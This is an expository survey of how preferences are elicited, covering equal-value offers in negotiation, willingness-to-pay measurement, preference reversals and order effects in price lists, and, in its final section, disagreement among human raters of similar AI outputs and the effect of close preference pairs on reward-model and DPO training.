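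The three effects do not include the sender learning more about the recipient. Program on Negotiation does say that, according to Medvec, Galinsky and Leonardelli, three equivalent offers help a negotiator acquire valuable information from the other party. Jun Gu, another author of the 2019 paper, told Monash Business School that the recipient's reactions reveal her priorities. Both claims are plausible, and the employer's inference about leave shows how a sender could learn this way. But better deals are weak evidence for them, because all three effects could occur even if the sender ignored the reply. A recipient can take the best package offered, or soften her counteroffer out of goodwill, without the sender understanding why.

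A direct test would be simple to run in a classroom exercise with assigned payoffs. After the first reply, the researcher could ask senders to estimate the recipient's payoffs, then compare the errors of those who had sent several offers, sent one offer, or only asked questions.

### Software that sends several offers

Human senders may behave more warmly when they offer a choice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the offers from that of the senders' manner. A computer program can behave the same way whether or not it offers a choice. In Yang, Singhal and Xu (2009), *Offer with Choices and Accept with Delay*, 110 people from industry negotiated four issues of a business purchase with an automated seller.

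The experiment varied two features of the program. It made either one offer at a time or several that were worth the same to the program. It also either accepted the buyer's offer as soon as that offer passed a threshold or delayed accepting it. The four combinations had an average of about 27 buyers each.

When the program sent several offers at once, the negotiations were more efficient and the buyers reacted more favourably. Delayed acceptance brought the deals closer to the *Nash solution*, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. *Alternate Strategies for a Win-Win Seeking Agent in Agent-Human Negotiations* (Yang, Singhal and Xu, 2012), a later account of the research, reports that the two strategies can increase the rate of agreement and the value of the deals to each side and to both together. It also reports that they can bring deals closer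 to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. It describes the buyers' impressions more cautiously, saying that they remained positive.

These results suggest that the benefits don't depend on a human sender's charm. As with the students, however, the outcomes measure deals and impressions, so they don't show how accurately the program could have stated a buyer's priorities.

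Work on negotiation between two programs shows how good deals can come about without such knowledge. Sycara, Lai and Li (2006), in *A Decentralized Model for Multi-attribute Negotiations*, proposed a method that needs no mediator, and Lai, Sycara and Li (2008), in *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, extended the account. The two programs take turns:

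1. One program makes a limited number of offers.
2. The other picks the best of them. If it rejects that one too, it becomes the proposer.
3. The new proposer looks along one of its own indifference curves for the package closest to the best offer it has just received.
4. It uses that package as a starting point, picks several others at random from the area around it, and sends them all.

In their experiments, the programs reached deals close to the Pareto frontier even when their preferences were complex and neither knew the other's.

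Geometry helps explain why. On a graph with pay on one axis and leave on the other, the shortest line from an offer to a smooth indifference curve meets the curve at a right angle. If the two programs keep to fixed curves and go back and forth until their closest offers stop moving, the shortest line between those offers meets both curves at right angles, so the curves have the same slope at those points. The slope is the rate at which a program would trade leave for pay. Since both programs now have the same rate, no further swap can help them both. To reach a deal, one or both must lower their demands until the curves meet.

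Neither program has to estimate the other's exchange rate. The rates converge because each program keeps moving towards what the other has offered or picked. An observer could still work out both rates from the final deal.

### When a recipient gains by hiding her preferences

The calculations so far assume that recipients answer honestly. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* explains why bargaining theorists expect otherwise when a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time. The buyer and seller could jointly do better if both named the price at which they were indifferent between trading and walking away. But each gains by shading, where the buyer bids below her value and the seller asks for more than his cost. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and the two sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both.

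The standard mathematical example shows how much bargainers can lose this way. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the best-known equilibrium, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. They reach a deal 28% of the time, although a deal would benefit both 50% of the time. Most of the missed deals would have produced only small gains, so the two sides still get about 84% of the total possible gains.

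The same incentive affects direct questions about priorities. Suppose our employer asks the candidate how much each of ten extra days of leave is worth to her, and says he will charge halfway between her answer and what a day costs him. Her true rate is $700. As far as she knows, his cost could be anything from $0 to $800 a day, with every figure equally likely. If she answers *r*, she gets the leave whenever his cost is below *r*, and her expected gain per day, in dollars, is

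(700r − ¾r²) / 800.

Her expected gain is largest when *r* is $467, two-thirds of her true rate. An honest answer would give her $153 a day, while the false one gives her $204. The chance that they agree on the extra leave falls from 88% to 58%. An employer who believed her answer would underestimate her rate by a third.

Suppose he instead offers the two contracts he values equally and lets her choose one as the final contract. The second contract in effect charges her $400 a day for the extra leave. He set that price before she replied, so her reply can't lower it and only decides whether she buys the leave. Since the leave is worth $700 a day to her, she does best by choosing the second contract. This is the strongest argument for trusting choices over direct answers when the respondent has something at stake.

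The employer gives up profit for this honesty by letting her have the leave at cost. He could charge $500 a day and make a profit whenever a candidate took the second contract. She would still have no reason to choose falsely, but the two contracts would no longer be worth the same to him. Candidates who value leave at $450 a day would also turn down a trade that could have benefited both sides.

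Equal offers make one kind of bluff risky. Suppose the candidate pretends to prefer the first contract, hoping the employer will raise the salary in the second to win her over. The employer is equally happy with either contract, so he can just accept her choice, and she loses the $3,000 she would have gained by choosing honestly.

A recipient has more reason to hide her preferences when the choice isn't final. If the employer asks only which contract she leans towards, and she names the second, he may withdraw it and offer 20 days at $94,000. Even a final choice can hurt her when the contract comes up for renewal, because he will know that she values leave at more than $400 a day and can charge more for additional days. If she expects to deal with him for years, she might accept a contract she values less now to keep him from finding out.

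She can also claim that every offer is too low, as the candidate with the three packages did. Equal offers don't test that claim, because they show how she would trade one issue for another, not how good a deal she needs before she will sign.

Zheng and colleagues propose a way to discourage negotiators from holding out. Each negotiator concedes as much as she judges the others to have conceded, so one who concedes nothing gets no concessions in return. They prove that a rational negotiator has no incentive to depart from this rule, even when nobody knows anyone else's preferences. But the rule applies to negotiators who make one offer at a time, and it governs how much they concede. It doesn't stop someone from misrepresenting which issues she cares about.

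The sender also has information to protect. If the candidate knows that the two contracts are equal to the employer, she can divide the $4,000 difference in pay by the ten days and learn exactly what a day of leave is worth to him. He learns only that a day is worth more than $400 to her. She can then ask for 30 days at $92,000, which is worth the same to him, and keep the whole gain from the extra leave. The advice not to reveal that the offers are equal therefore makes sense for the sender. Gu, however, counts it as an advantage of the method that the offers show the other side which issues the sender values most. Sharing that information can help both sides find trades, but it also strengthens the recipient's position in dividing the gains.

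### Compared with asking for priorities

David Lax and James Sebenius call this tension the negotiator's dilemma. According to the Program on Negotiation, the other side may take advantage of a negotiator who shares her priorities, while a negotiator who conceals them may miss a valuable trade or reach no deal. A direct question presents the recipient with this dilemma. A choice between offers reveals much less about her, since it shows only whether her rate is above or below the sender's.

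That small amount of information is often what the sender needs. Suppose the candidate says truthfully that pay matters more to her than leave. The employer still doesn't know whether to offer more leave, because that depends on whether she values a day of leave at more than $400. Her choice between the two contracts shows whether she does.

If she honestly said $700, he would learn more and could design the best contract for both of them in one step, while a series of offers might take several rounds. Direct questions can also uncover issues he never thought to include. A candidate who badly needs to start work after the school run can say so when asked what matters to her, but her choices between packages of pay and leave won't reveal it. When the two sides trust each other, or their interests mostly agree, asking is probably quicker and more informative.

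Leonardelli and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both compared making several offers with making one. Neither group compared several offers with a plain question about priorities, so the experiments don't settle which of those two methods is more accurate. The argument that people are more honest when they choose than when they answer a question is based on incentives, and it is convincing when the choice is final and the recipient understands the offers.

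A negotiator can combine direct questions with a choice between offers. The employer might first ask the candidate what she cares about, build the contracts around her answer, and then see which one she takes. If she says that leave is worth $700 a day to her but picks the contract with 10 days, he has good reason to test that figure with a different trade before relying on it.

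## Choice questions and direct questions checked against real decisions

Suppose a safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people chose between bets like these and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, which psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

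In the first experiment, 73% of 173 students reversed in this way on every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer, and 83% of the students never showed it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but confirmed it. Their participants priced the long shot higher after 56% of their choices of the safe bet when they had nothing at stake, and after 70% when they played for money.

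Scale compatibility is one explanation. People naming a price may start from the $16 prize and adjust too little for the chance of losing, while people making a choice may pay more attention to the chance of winning.

A person who gives both answers can lose money by acting on them. Suppose she will buy or sell the long shot for $5 and the safe bet for $4. A trader sells her the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safe bet back. She now has neither bet and is a dollar poorer. At least one of her answers has to change, but changing either the choice or the prices would prevent the loss, so the loss doesn't show which answer was wrong.

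Average winnings can't settle whether people's choices or their prices better reflect what they value, because a person may reasonably dislike risk. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had people also compare each bet with a sure sum of money, and traced about two-thirds of the reversals to people pricing the long shot too high. But they judged the prices against further choices. Someone who distrusted choices would want evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as what people pay with their own money.

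### What people say they would pay

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, used 77 studies to compare what people said they would pay for a product with what people paid, or committed to paying, for the same product. Across 115 comparisons, the hypothetical figure was on average 21% higher than the real one, a gap economists call *hypothetical bias*.

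Most of the real figures came from auctions or from a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. In the lottery, a buyer states the most she would pay, and the seller then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing. Her figure can't change the price, so she has no reason to misstate it, just as the job candidate has no reason to misstate a preference between two final contracts.

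The incentive to avoid small errors is weak, though. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, a buyer who overstates her value by $1 has a one-in-ten chance of overpaying. When she does overpay, it is by 50 cents on average, so her expected loss is five cents.

Schmidt and Bijmolt also compared two ways of asking the hypothetical question. With direct methods, people state the most they would pay or say whether they would accept particular prices. With indirect methods, people compare products that differ in several attributes, including price, and the researcher infers values from their answers. The usual indirect method is *conjoint analysis*, in which people typically choose one of several products or none. The researcher estimates how much each attribute and price adds to a product's value, then finds the highest price at which the respondent would find buying the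 product at least as good as buying nothing.

Many marketing researchers expect the indirect methods to be more accurate, because choosing among products resembles shopping. A question about price alone may make people unusually conscious of price, or tempt them to give a low figure to influence what shops charge. Nagle and Müller write in their pricing textbook that direct questioning "should never be accepted as a valid methodology".

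Direct methods instead came closer to real payments, overstating them by about 20% on average, compared with about 26% for indirect methods. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated that indirect methods overstated payments by roughly a further 10%. For an everyday product worth $10 to people, their model predicts an answer of $10.90 to a direct question and an estimate of $11.90 from choices. For goods that people search hard for before buying, it predicts overstatements of 28% and 40% respectively. In student-only samples, direct questions came out 2% too low and choices 7% too high.

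Schmidt and Bijmolt still found a difference between direct and indirect methods when they restored two extreme results they had excluded and when they changed the statistical model. But the comparison rests on 85 direct measurements and only 30 indirect ones, mostly from different studies of different products. The type of product also affected the results more than whether the question was direct or indirect.

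The benchmark may also favour direct questions. In 106 of the 115 comparisons, researchers measured the real value directly, usually by having people name a price. Someone who starts from the wrong number when answering a direct question may do the same in an auction, and the two figures will then agree even though both are wrong. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the way researchers measured the real value had no significant effect, but only nine comparisons used an indirect measure, too few to rule one out.

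Real bids can also change. When participants had practised the real-payment auction beforehand, the predicted overstatement rose to 33% for direct questions and 46% for choices. The practice probably lowered the real bids, since it should not change what people say they would pay in a hypothetical survey.

Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two reasons why choice questions might do worse. People may make their first choice somewhat arbitrarily and then stay consistent with it, which produces stable answers that don't match what they would pay. They may also attend to which product is cheaper and neglect how much each one costs. A commuter who consistently chooses an $80 train ticket over a $100 one might not buy either with her own money.

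### Four methods and real purchases

Purchases are a better benchmark than auctions, because people buy things at posted prices all the time. *How Should Consumers' Willingness to Pay Be Measured?* (2011) compared four methods with real purchases. Two of them, an open question about price and conjoint analysis, were hypothetical. In the other two, the random-price lottery and a second version of conjoint analysis, people's answers could commit them to buying.

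Schmidt and Bijmolt describe two ways to give conjoint answers consequences. The researcher can pick one of the respondent's choices at random and carry it out, so any choice might count. Or the researcher can use all her choices to estimate what a particular product is worth to her, then enter that figure for her in the random-price lottery.

Both methods with consequences could pass the study's statistical tests and its tests of business decisions. People were also much more likely to decline to buy anything when their conjoint choices could commit them to a purchase. In *Measuring Consumers’ Willingness to Pay. Which Method Fits Best?*, Miller, Hofstetter and colleagues (2014) describe the overall advantage of methods with consequences as slight and say the best method depends on the market.

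The 2011 study raises the possibility that the hypothetical methods could still lead a firm to the right price. This could happen, for example, if the survey exaggerates the number of buyers by the same proportion at every price. A firm's profit is its margin on each sale times the number of sales, so if the survey overstates sales by 20% at every price, it also overstates profit by 20%, and the most profitable price stays the same. The firm would set the right price but order too much stock. If everyone instead overstates the most they would pay by 20%, the firm will usually charge too much.

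*How Should Consumers' Willingness to Pay Be Measured?* also found that people were more sensitive to price in the methods with consequences than in real purchases. If that holds generally, auctions and lotteries make people somewhat too careful with money, and part of the 21% gap in the meta-analysis comes from error in the benchmark.

### Weights that people state themselves

A firm designing a laptop, or an employer designing a contract, needs to know both the most people would pay and how they trade one attribute for another. Market researchers have two main ways to find out. They can infer how much each attribute matters from people's choices or ratings of whole packages, as in conjoint analysis, or they can use the *self-explicated* method, which asks people to rate each level of each attribute and say how important each attribute is.

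Stated weights are unreliable when respondents ignore the range of options, because "How important is pay?" has no definite answer until they know how much pay could vary. Suppose the jobs on offer pay between $46,000 and $50,000 and give between 10 and 20 days of leave, and an applicant gives 50 points to pay and 50 to leave. If the points measure the value of going from the worst level to the best, her answer implies that ten more days of leave are worth $4,000. If pay ranged from $40,000 to $50,000, the same points would imply that they are worth $10,000. People who answer from a general sense that pay and leave matter equally will give the same points in both cases, and the asker will infer two very different exchange rates.

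In a review first published in 2000, Henrik Sattler and Susanne Hensel-Börner looked at 23 published comparisons of conjoint analysis and self-explicated weights. Most found either no significant difference in reliability or in predicting people's preferences, or an advantage for self-explicated weights. The usual test of prediction is whether the estimated weights identify the option respondents prefer in a further question about whole products. That question resembles a conjoint task, so the test should favor conjoint analysis, which makes its lack of a clear advantage more striking. But the test can't show whether either method predicts what people do with their own money.

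In 2011, Oded Netzer and V. Srinivasan proposed a better way to ask for weights. Respondents first rank the attributes by importance and then divide points between two attributes at a time, much as Slovic's students did. A computer chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. Netzer and Srinivasan reported that their method predicted choices better than adaptive conjoint analysis or the polyhedral method.

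In this study, people answered direct questions with numbers, but they always compared two attributes, and the computer looked for the most informative question to ask. Some of the advantages that survey designers attribute to choice questions may therefore come from comparing things in pairs and asking informative questions, both of which are also possible with direct questions.

### Milkshakes and bids

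In the choice tasks used for these comparisons, the products in a question could differ widely in value to the respondent. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues came much closer to the near-equal case in a Cambridge laboratory study, *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*. They searched for packages that each participant valued equally, then checked the results against bids.

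The packages were made up of two milkshakes, one high in fat with no added sugar and the other sugary and low in fat. The 24 participants chose between packages on a screen and drank small amounts throughout the session. In a typical question, one package held 8 ml of the sugary milkshake and none of the fatty one. The other held a fixed 0.5 ml or 2 ml of the fatty milkshake and an amount of the sugary one that varied from trial to trial. The side of the screen on which each package appeared also varied.

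Participants chose the second package more often when it contained more of the sugary milkshake. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's choices to find the amount of sugary milkshake at which she would take each package half the time. Suppose that amount was 5 ml when the package also held 2 ml of the fatty milkshake. She would be giving up 3 ml of the sugary milkshake for 2 ml of the fatty one, an exchange rate of 1.5 to 1. The researchers repeated the search with other amounts until they had enough points to draw an indifference curve.

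Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found orderly curves that did not cross and that showed participants giving up some of one milkshake for more of the other. A participant who considered only one of the milkshakes would have produced lines parallel to one of the axes. The curves passed tests in which the researchers left out some of the data. They also correlated with participants' bids for the same packages in a version of the random-price lottery.

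This is good evidence that choices around a point of indifference can measure an exchange rate. A rule that only breaks exact ties would barely move the curve, but a consistent bias towards one milkshake would shift the whole curve if it were large enough to outweigh a real difference.

The bids are an independent check on the order in which people value packages, but a weaker check on how much they value them, because the correlation would be just as high if a participant bid twice what each package was worth to her. The experiment also suited the method unusually well. Participants knew both drinks, drank them within minutes, and could compare them by taste alone. An applicant weighing salary against leave, or a hospital weighing years of life against fairness, has no shared experience like taste by which to compare the two.

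### The order of the questions

Answers also have to hold up when the order of the questions changes. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022) tested this in South Africa in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*. A *multiple price list* is a series of choices between the same two things at changing values. In this one, 506 people made ten choices between an electricity voucher and cash. At one end, the voucher was worth 100 rand and the cash 60. At the other end, these values were reversed. In the middle, the two were one rand apart. Participants knew that one of the choices would be paid out.

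About half the lists began with the voucher at its highest value. In those, people appeared willing to give up 8.9 rand to receive a voucher instead of cash. In lists that ran in the opposite order, the estimate was −2.4 rand, which was not clearly different from zero. A researcher who used only one order would have concluded either that people valued the voucher well above its face value or that they were indifferent between voucher and cash. Jack and colleagues put the average bias at 5.8 rand in favour of whichever option began the list with the higher value. An option's position on the left or right of the screen made little difference.

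This bias matters most for close pairs. Jack and colleagues estimated that random error in a single choice had a standard deviation of about 23 rand. With errors of that size, a person who valued the two options equally would pick the one that had started higher about 60% of the time, or 40% if the list were reversed. If she valued one option 40 rand more than the other, she would pick it between 93% and 97% of the time, depending on the order. This calculation treats the bias as constant down the list. When Jack and colleagues estimated it separately for each choice, it grew and then shrank, which they take as a hint that it is larger when the options are closer in value.

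Some people also contradicted themselves: 24% switched between voucher and cash more than once, although someone with a fixed rate should switch at most once. Another 30% never switched, which would mean they would always give up at least 40 rand for their preferred form of payment. Of those who never switched, 63% chose the voucher when it started high and 45% when it started low, so at least some of these apparently firm preferences depended on the order.

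Some researchers stop the list as soon as a person switches, which hides the contradictions. When Jack and colleagues analysed their own data as if they had stopped there, the estimates for the two orders became 1.8 and 3.7 rand, and the order effect seemed to disappear. It was still present, but an opposite bias offset it, because any mistaken early switch ends the list and makes the option that started high look less valuable than it is.

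*Valuation using multiple price list formats*, by Anderson, Harrison and colleagues, is more favourable, concluding that price lists give fairly precise valuations that are robust to possible framing effects. Both findings could be true. Jack and colleagues point out that earlier work paid little attention to order, and they expect more errors among people with less schooling in reading and arithmetic. They cite an error rate of only 2.4% in a postal survey of American energy customers.

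A direct question avoids the effects of a list, since the respondent sees only one question. It can still bias answers in other ways, for example when the range of possible prices suggests a starting number. Asking half the respondents in each order is an easy remedy for lists. It cancels the bias in the average if the bias is about equally strong in both directions, but it doesn't correct any one person's answers. To learn a particular person's exchange rate, one would have to ask her the questions in both orders.

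Similar habits show up in judgements that have nothing to do with value. Jack and colleagues describe Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classified the rotation of galaxies from photographs. The volunteers marked about 52% as turning anticlockwise, and still marked more than 51% as anticlockwise when the organisers gave them mirror images of the same galaxies. The excess therefore came from the volunteers or the position of the buttons rather than the galaxies, and the original photographs alone could not have revealed this.

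### Asking again, and paying for the answer

In the kidney studies, people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. A survey of near-equal pairs will therefore look less reliable than a survey of easy pairs, even when the same people answer both with equal care.

The repeatability of choices is also hard to compare with that of ratings. If a good mood leads someone to rate every job one point higher than she did last week, her ratings have changed but her ranking of the jobs has not. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which comparisons were typically more consistent over time than scores, which can drift with a person's mood or the weather. This consistency is an advantage when the asker only needs to know which option is better.

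Real stakes improve accuracy more than consistency. They reduce how much people overstate what they would pay, and they make people more willing to decline a purchase. But Grether and Plott's participants reversed their preferences even when playing for money, and the South Africans contradicted themselves even though one of their choices counted. Money gives people a reason to answer carefully and honestly, but those who don't know how much of one thing they would trade for another still won't know, and they can still anchor on a number they are shown.

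When the stakes are real and the choice is between a product and money, the two formats can agree closely. In *Quick and easy?*, Asioli, Mignani and Alfnes (2021) had 165 people in Norway value healthy snack bars. About half stated the most they would pay in the random-price lottery, and the others answered yes or no to a list of prices. The values did not differ significantly, though with about 80 people in each group the study could have missed a modest difference. They also cite a study of tomato buyers in Tanzania in which different methods with real stakes gave closely related values.

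This agreement contrasts with the reversals between bets, which may be because the choices take a different form. Whether a person says yes or no to a price or names one herself, she compares a product with a sum of money. When she chooses between two bets, she can go by the chance of winning without pricing either one. Similarly, in a choice between a safer and a cheaper medical treatment, where the prominence effect appears, she can go by safety without putting a price on it.

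### Effort and error

Survey designers often favour choices because they are easier. In the snack-bar experiment, people who saw the price list found the method easier to understand and their answers easier to decide on, but they took about as long as people who stated a price directly. An experiment by Brebner and Sonnemans, cited by Asioli and colleagues, produced similar values with both methods, but the price list took much longer. Each question on a list is simple, but there are many of them, whereas the direct method needs only one stated price.

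Asioli and colleagues recommend price lists, which are easier to understand, when there is little time to explain the method, or when a complicated method might deter some people from taking part and make the sample unrepresentative. Misunderstanding can also be easier to detect with a price list, because a confused person may switch back and forth between options, while in the random-price lottery they give a single number that looks like any other.

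Zintgraf and colleagues tested three ways of asking for comparisons, using both simulated users and people. In pairwise comparison, people choose between two options. In ranking, they place each new option in a growing list. In clustering, they pick the best option and sort the rest into groups. Ranking worked best for learning what users wanted, and people preferred it to the other two methods.

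Part of the reason is that their version of pairwise choice can reveal less than a full ranking. The winner of each comparison faced a new option next, so ten options require nine choices. If the first option beats all the others, the asker learns which is best but nothing about the order of the other nine. A full ranking also gives nine pairs of neighbouring options, but these determine the whole order.

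Zintgraf and colleagues count both methods as providing the same amount of data, but each ranking question takes more work to answer. There are about 3.6 million ways to order ten options, and someone who could only compare two at a time might need 22 comparisons to find the right order. A person placing a new option in her list makes several of those comparisons in her head. Each ranking question therefore yields more information, and the participants seem not to have minded the extra work.

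Ranking is less attractive when a respondent finds several options nearly equal, because she has to order them even if she has no preference. Clustering lets her group them together, much like a survey with an "equal" button. It did worse than ranking in Zintgraf and colleagues' study, whereas an "undecided" answer was very useful in Flanigan and Si's simulations. This may be because Zintgraf and colleagues used only comparisons between clusters, so their program made no use of the fact that a person had put two options in the same cluster.

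### From ordinary choices to near-equal pairs

Only the milkshake experiment searched for packages that were equal in value to the person choosing. The bets were equal in average winnings, but someone who likes or dislikes risk may not value them equally. Price lists include some near-equal pairs between their extremes. The hypothetical surveys, purchase comparisons, conjoint studies and ranking experiments did not limit their choice tasks to near-equal options, and their results may change when every pair is close in value.

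Hypothetical bias is likely to carry over whenever one of the attributes is money. Suppose a commuter would actually pay $22 to save an hour, but her survey choices imply she would pay 21% more, or about $26.60. An adaptive survey that searches for trains she is indifferent between will settle on $26.60. Further questions will make that estimate more precise but no closer to $22. The survey will therefore end with trains that she considers nearly equal when answering but would find clearly unequal when buying a ticket.

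This error may not affect trade-offs that don't involve money. The people in the purchase study were less sensitive to price when nothing was at stake. If nothing else changes, the survey underweights money and overstates the dollar value of every other attribute by the same percentage. An applicant who would really pay $400 for a day of leave and $800 to work from home one day a week would appear willing to pay $484 and $968, but the survey would still correctly show that she would give up two days of leave to work from home one day a week. Schmidt and Bijmolt's comparisons are all in money, so they can't confirm this, and it would not hold if hypothetical questions also made people more generous, or more concerned with fairness, than they are in practice.

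## Human raters comparing AI outputs of similar quality

Suppose someone asks an AI model whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. One answer covers the risks, the doses and the alternatives. Another is less thorough but warns them more firmly to check with a pharmacist first. If a rater finds the two about equally good, they are a near-equal pair for her, and her choice might show how much completeness she would give up for caution. Another rater may find one of them clearly better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds wordy, or a cautious answer that suits a dangerous subject but annoys people in casual conversation.

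Developers fit a reward model, the reward function described earlier, to many such choices. The model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap r_chosen − r_rejected into the probability, *p*, that a rater would make that choice. Developers adjust the model to minimize the sum of −ln *p* over all the choices.

Each pick raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that pick. This value is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen answer is already three points ahead. Opposite picks partly cancel out, so if 60% of raters prefer the complete answer, the scores settle at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether every rater leaned slightly towards the complete answer, or 60% strongly preferred it and 40% strongly preferred the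 cautious one. Developers often keep only the majority's pick, so a 60–40 split is recorded as if it were unanimous.

### Noise or different values?

Agreement should fall as two answers get closer in quality, even among raters who value the same things. Under the logit formula, two raters who each have a 95% chance of picking the better answer agree 90.5% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, they agree 62.5% of the time, and if both consider the answers equally good, they agree 50% of the time. But as with the kidney patients, raters may disagree about a pair even when each finds the choice easy, so low agreement doesn't show that any rater found the answers nearly equal.

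Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of human judgements. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and their scores favoured different answers in 24% of about 12,000 pairs.

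Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. They listed length as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, a vague prompt in about a fifth of each, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, respectively. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes.

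The percentages alone don't support that conclusion. If every pair had a better answer and each of four raters independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Reading the pairs helps, but almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can mistake a slip for a difference in taste. Counting the same features in pairs on which raters agreed would be a fairer test. Stronger evidence comes from the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Slips on close pairs are less likely to produce strong preferences on both sides.

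The best way to separate noise from values is to ask the same rater the same question again. In the kidney studies, people mostly repeated their own answers to pairs that divided the group, so most of that disagreement came from differences between people. Developers can rarely check this, because raters seldom see the same output twice.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people scored equivalent material more than once, on a scale out of 100. In PRISM, people rated answers from AI models, and their scores for identical or nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different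 words, 29% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical material clearly different scores. They attributed 57% of these cases to the rater having no real preference, and another 32% to preferences that people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

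The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, developers can't safely assume that inconsistent ratings average out to the same verdict as consistent ones.

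The two studies show that both noise and differences in taste are common, but they don't reliably show how much of the disagreement comes from each. Reward models also tend to obscure this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 even where most raters had called a tie. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the question of what the combined judgement measures when several answers are acceptable. For a near-equal pair, it may measure only which acceptable answer more raters happened to lean towards.

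### Training on close pairs

If close pairs are so noisy, developers might do better to leave them out. Most experiments on this use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward gap then measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into a probability as before.

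Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs of answers scored by AI models. In about half of the pairs, the scores differed by less than one point, so the AI scorers rated these answers as close in value, though people might not have. Pang and colleagues divided the pairs into three bands by score gap and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller gaps performed worse.

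They then tried running DPO on only the clearer pairs, and afterwards training the model to imitate the chosen answer in each of the 7,387 closest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, this model's length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. Imitating the chosen answers also worked better than dropping the close pairs altogether. But on another test, Arena-Hard, the same model won 16.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.4% for DPO on all the pairs. When they treated the closest half of the collection this way, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

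Imitation doesn't use the rejected answer, so the close pairs may have helped because both answers were good, regardless of which one the scorers ranked higher. Training on the rejected answers instead would test this. If it worked about as well, the model would have learned very little from the scorers' choices.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also found that dropping difficult pairs helped. They trained models on half of a dataset and used them to predict the choices in the other half. They counted pairs as difficult if they had the highest loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the models gave to the recorded choice. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% compared with DPO on the full dataset.

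Gao and colleagues first suspected that the difficult pairs had wrong labels, so they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. This didn't help, which suggests that the labels were not mostly backwards. They could still have been uninformative, because reversing random labels only produces more random labels. Gao and colleagues argue that such pairs are too hard for the model. They found that a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%.

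Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap according to an already trained model. They used four datasets, including SHP, a collection of 385,000 human choices. Models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of the paper's comparisons.

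They use the argument behind utility balance, that an answer is most informative when the model can't predict it. But their measure takes the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one and keeps the pairs with the lowest values, including negative ones, so it doesn't select balanced pairs. A pair where the model gives the rejected answer a much higher reward ranks ahead of one where it gives both answers about the same reward. If the model's preference differs from the raters' on 30% of pairs, the selected 10% will contain only disagreements and no toss-ups.

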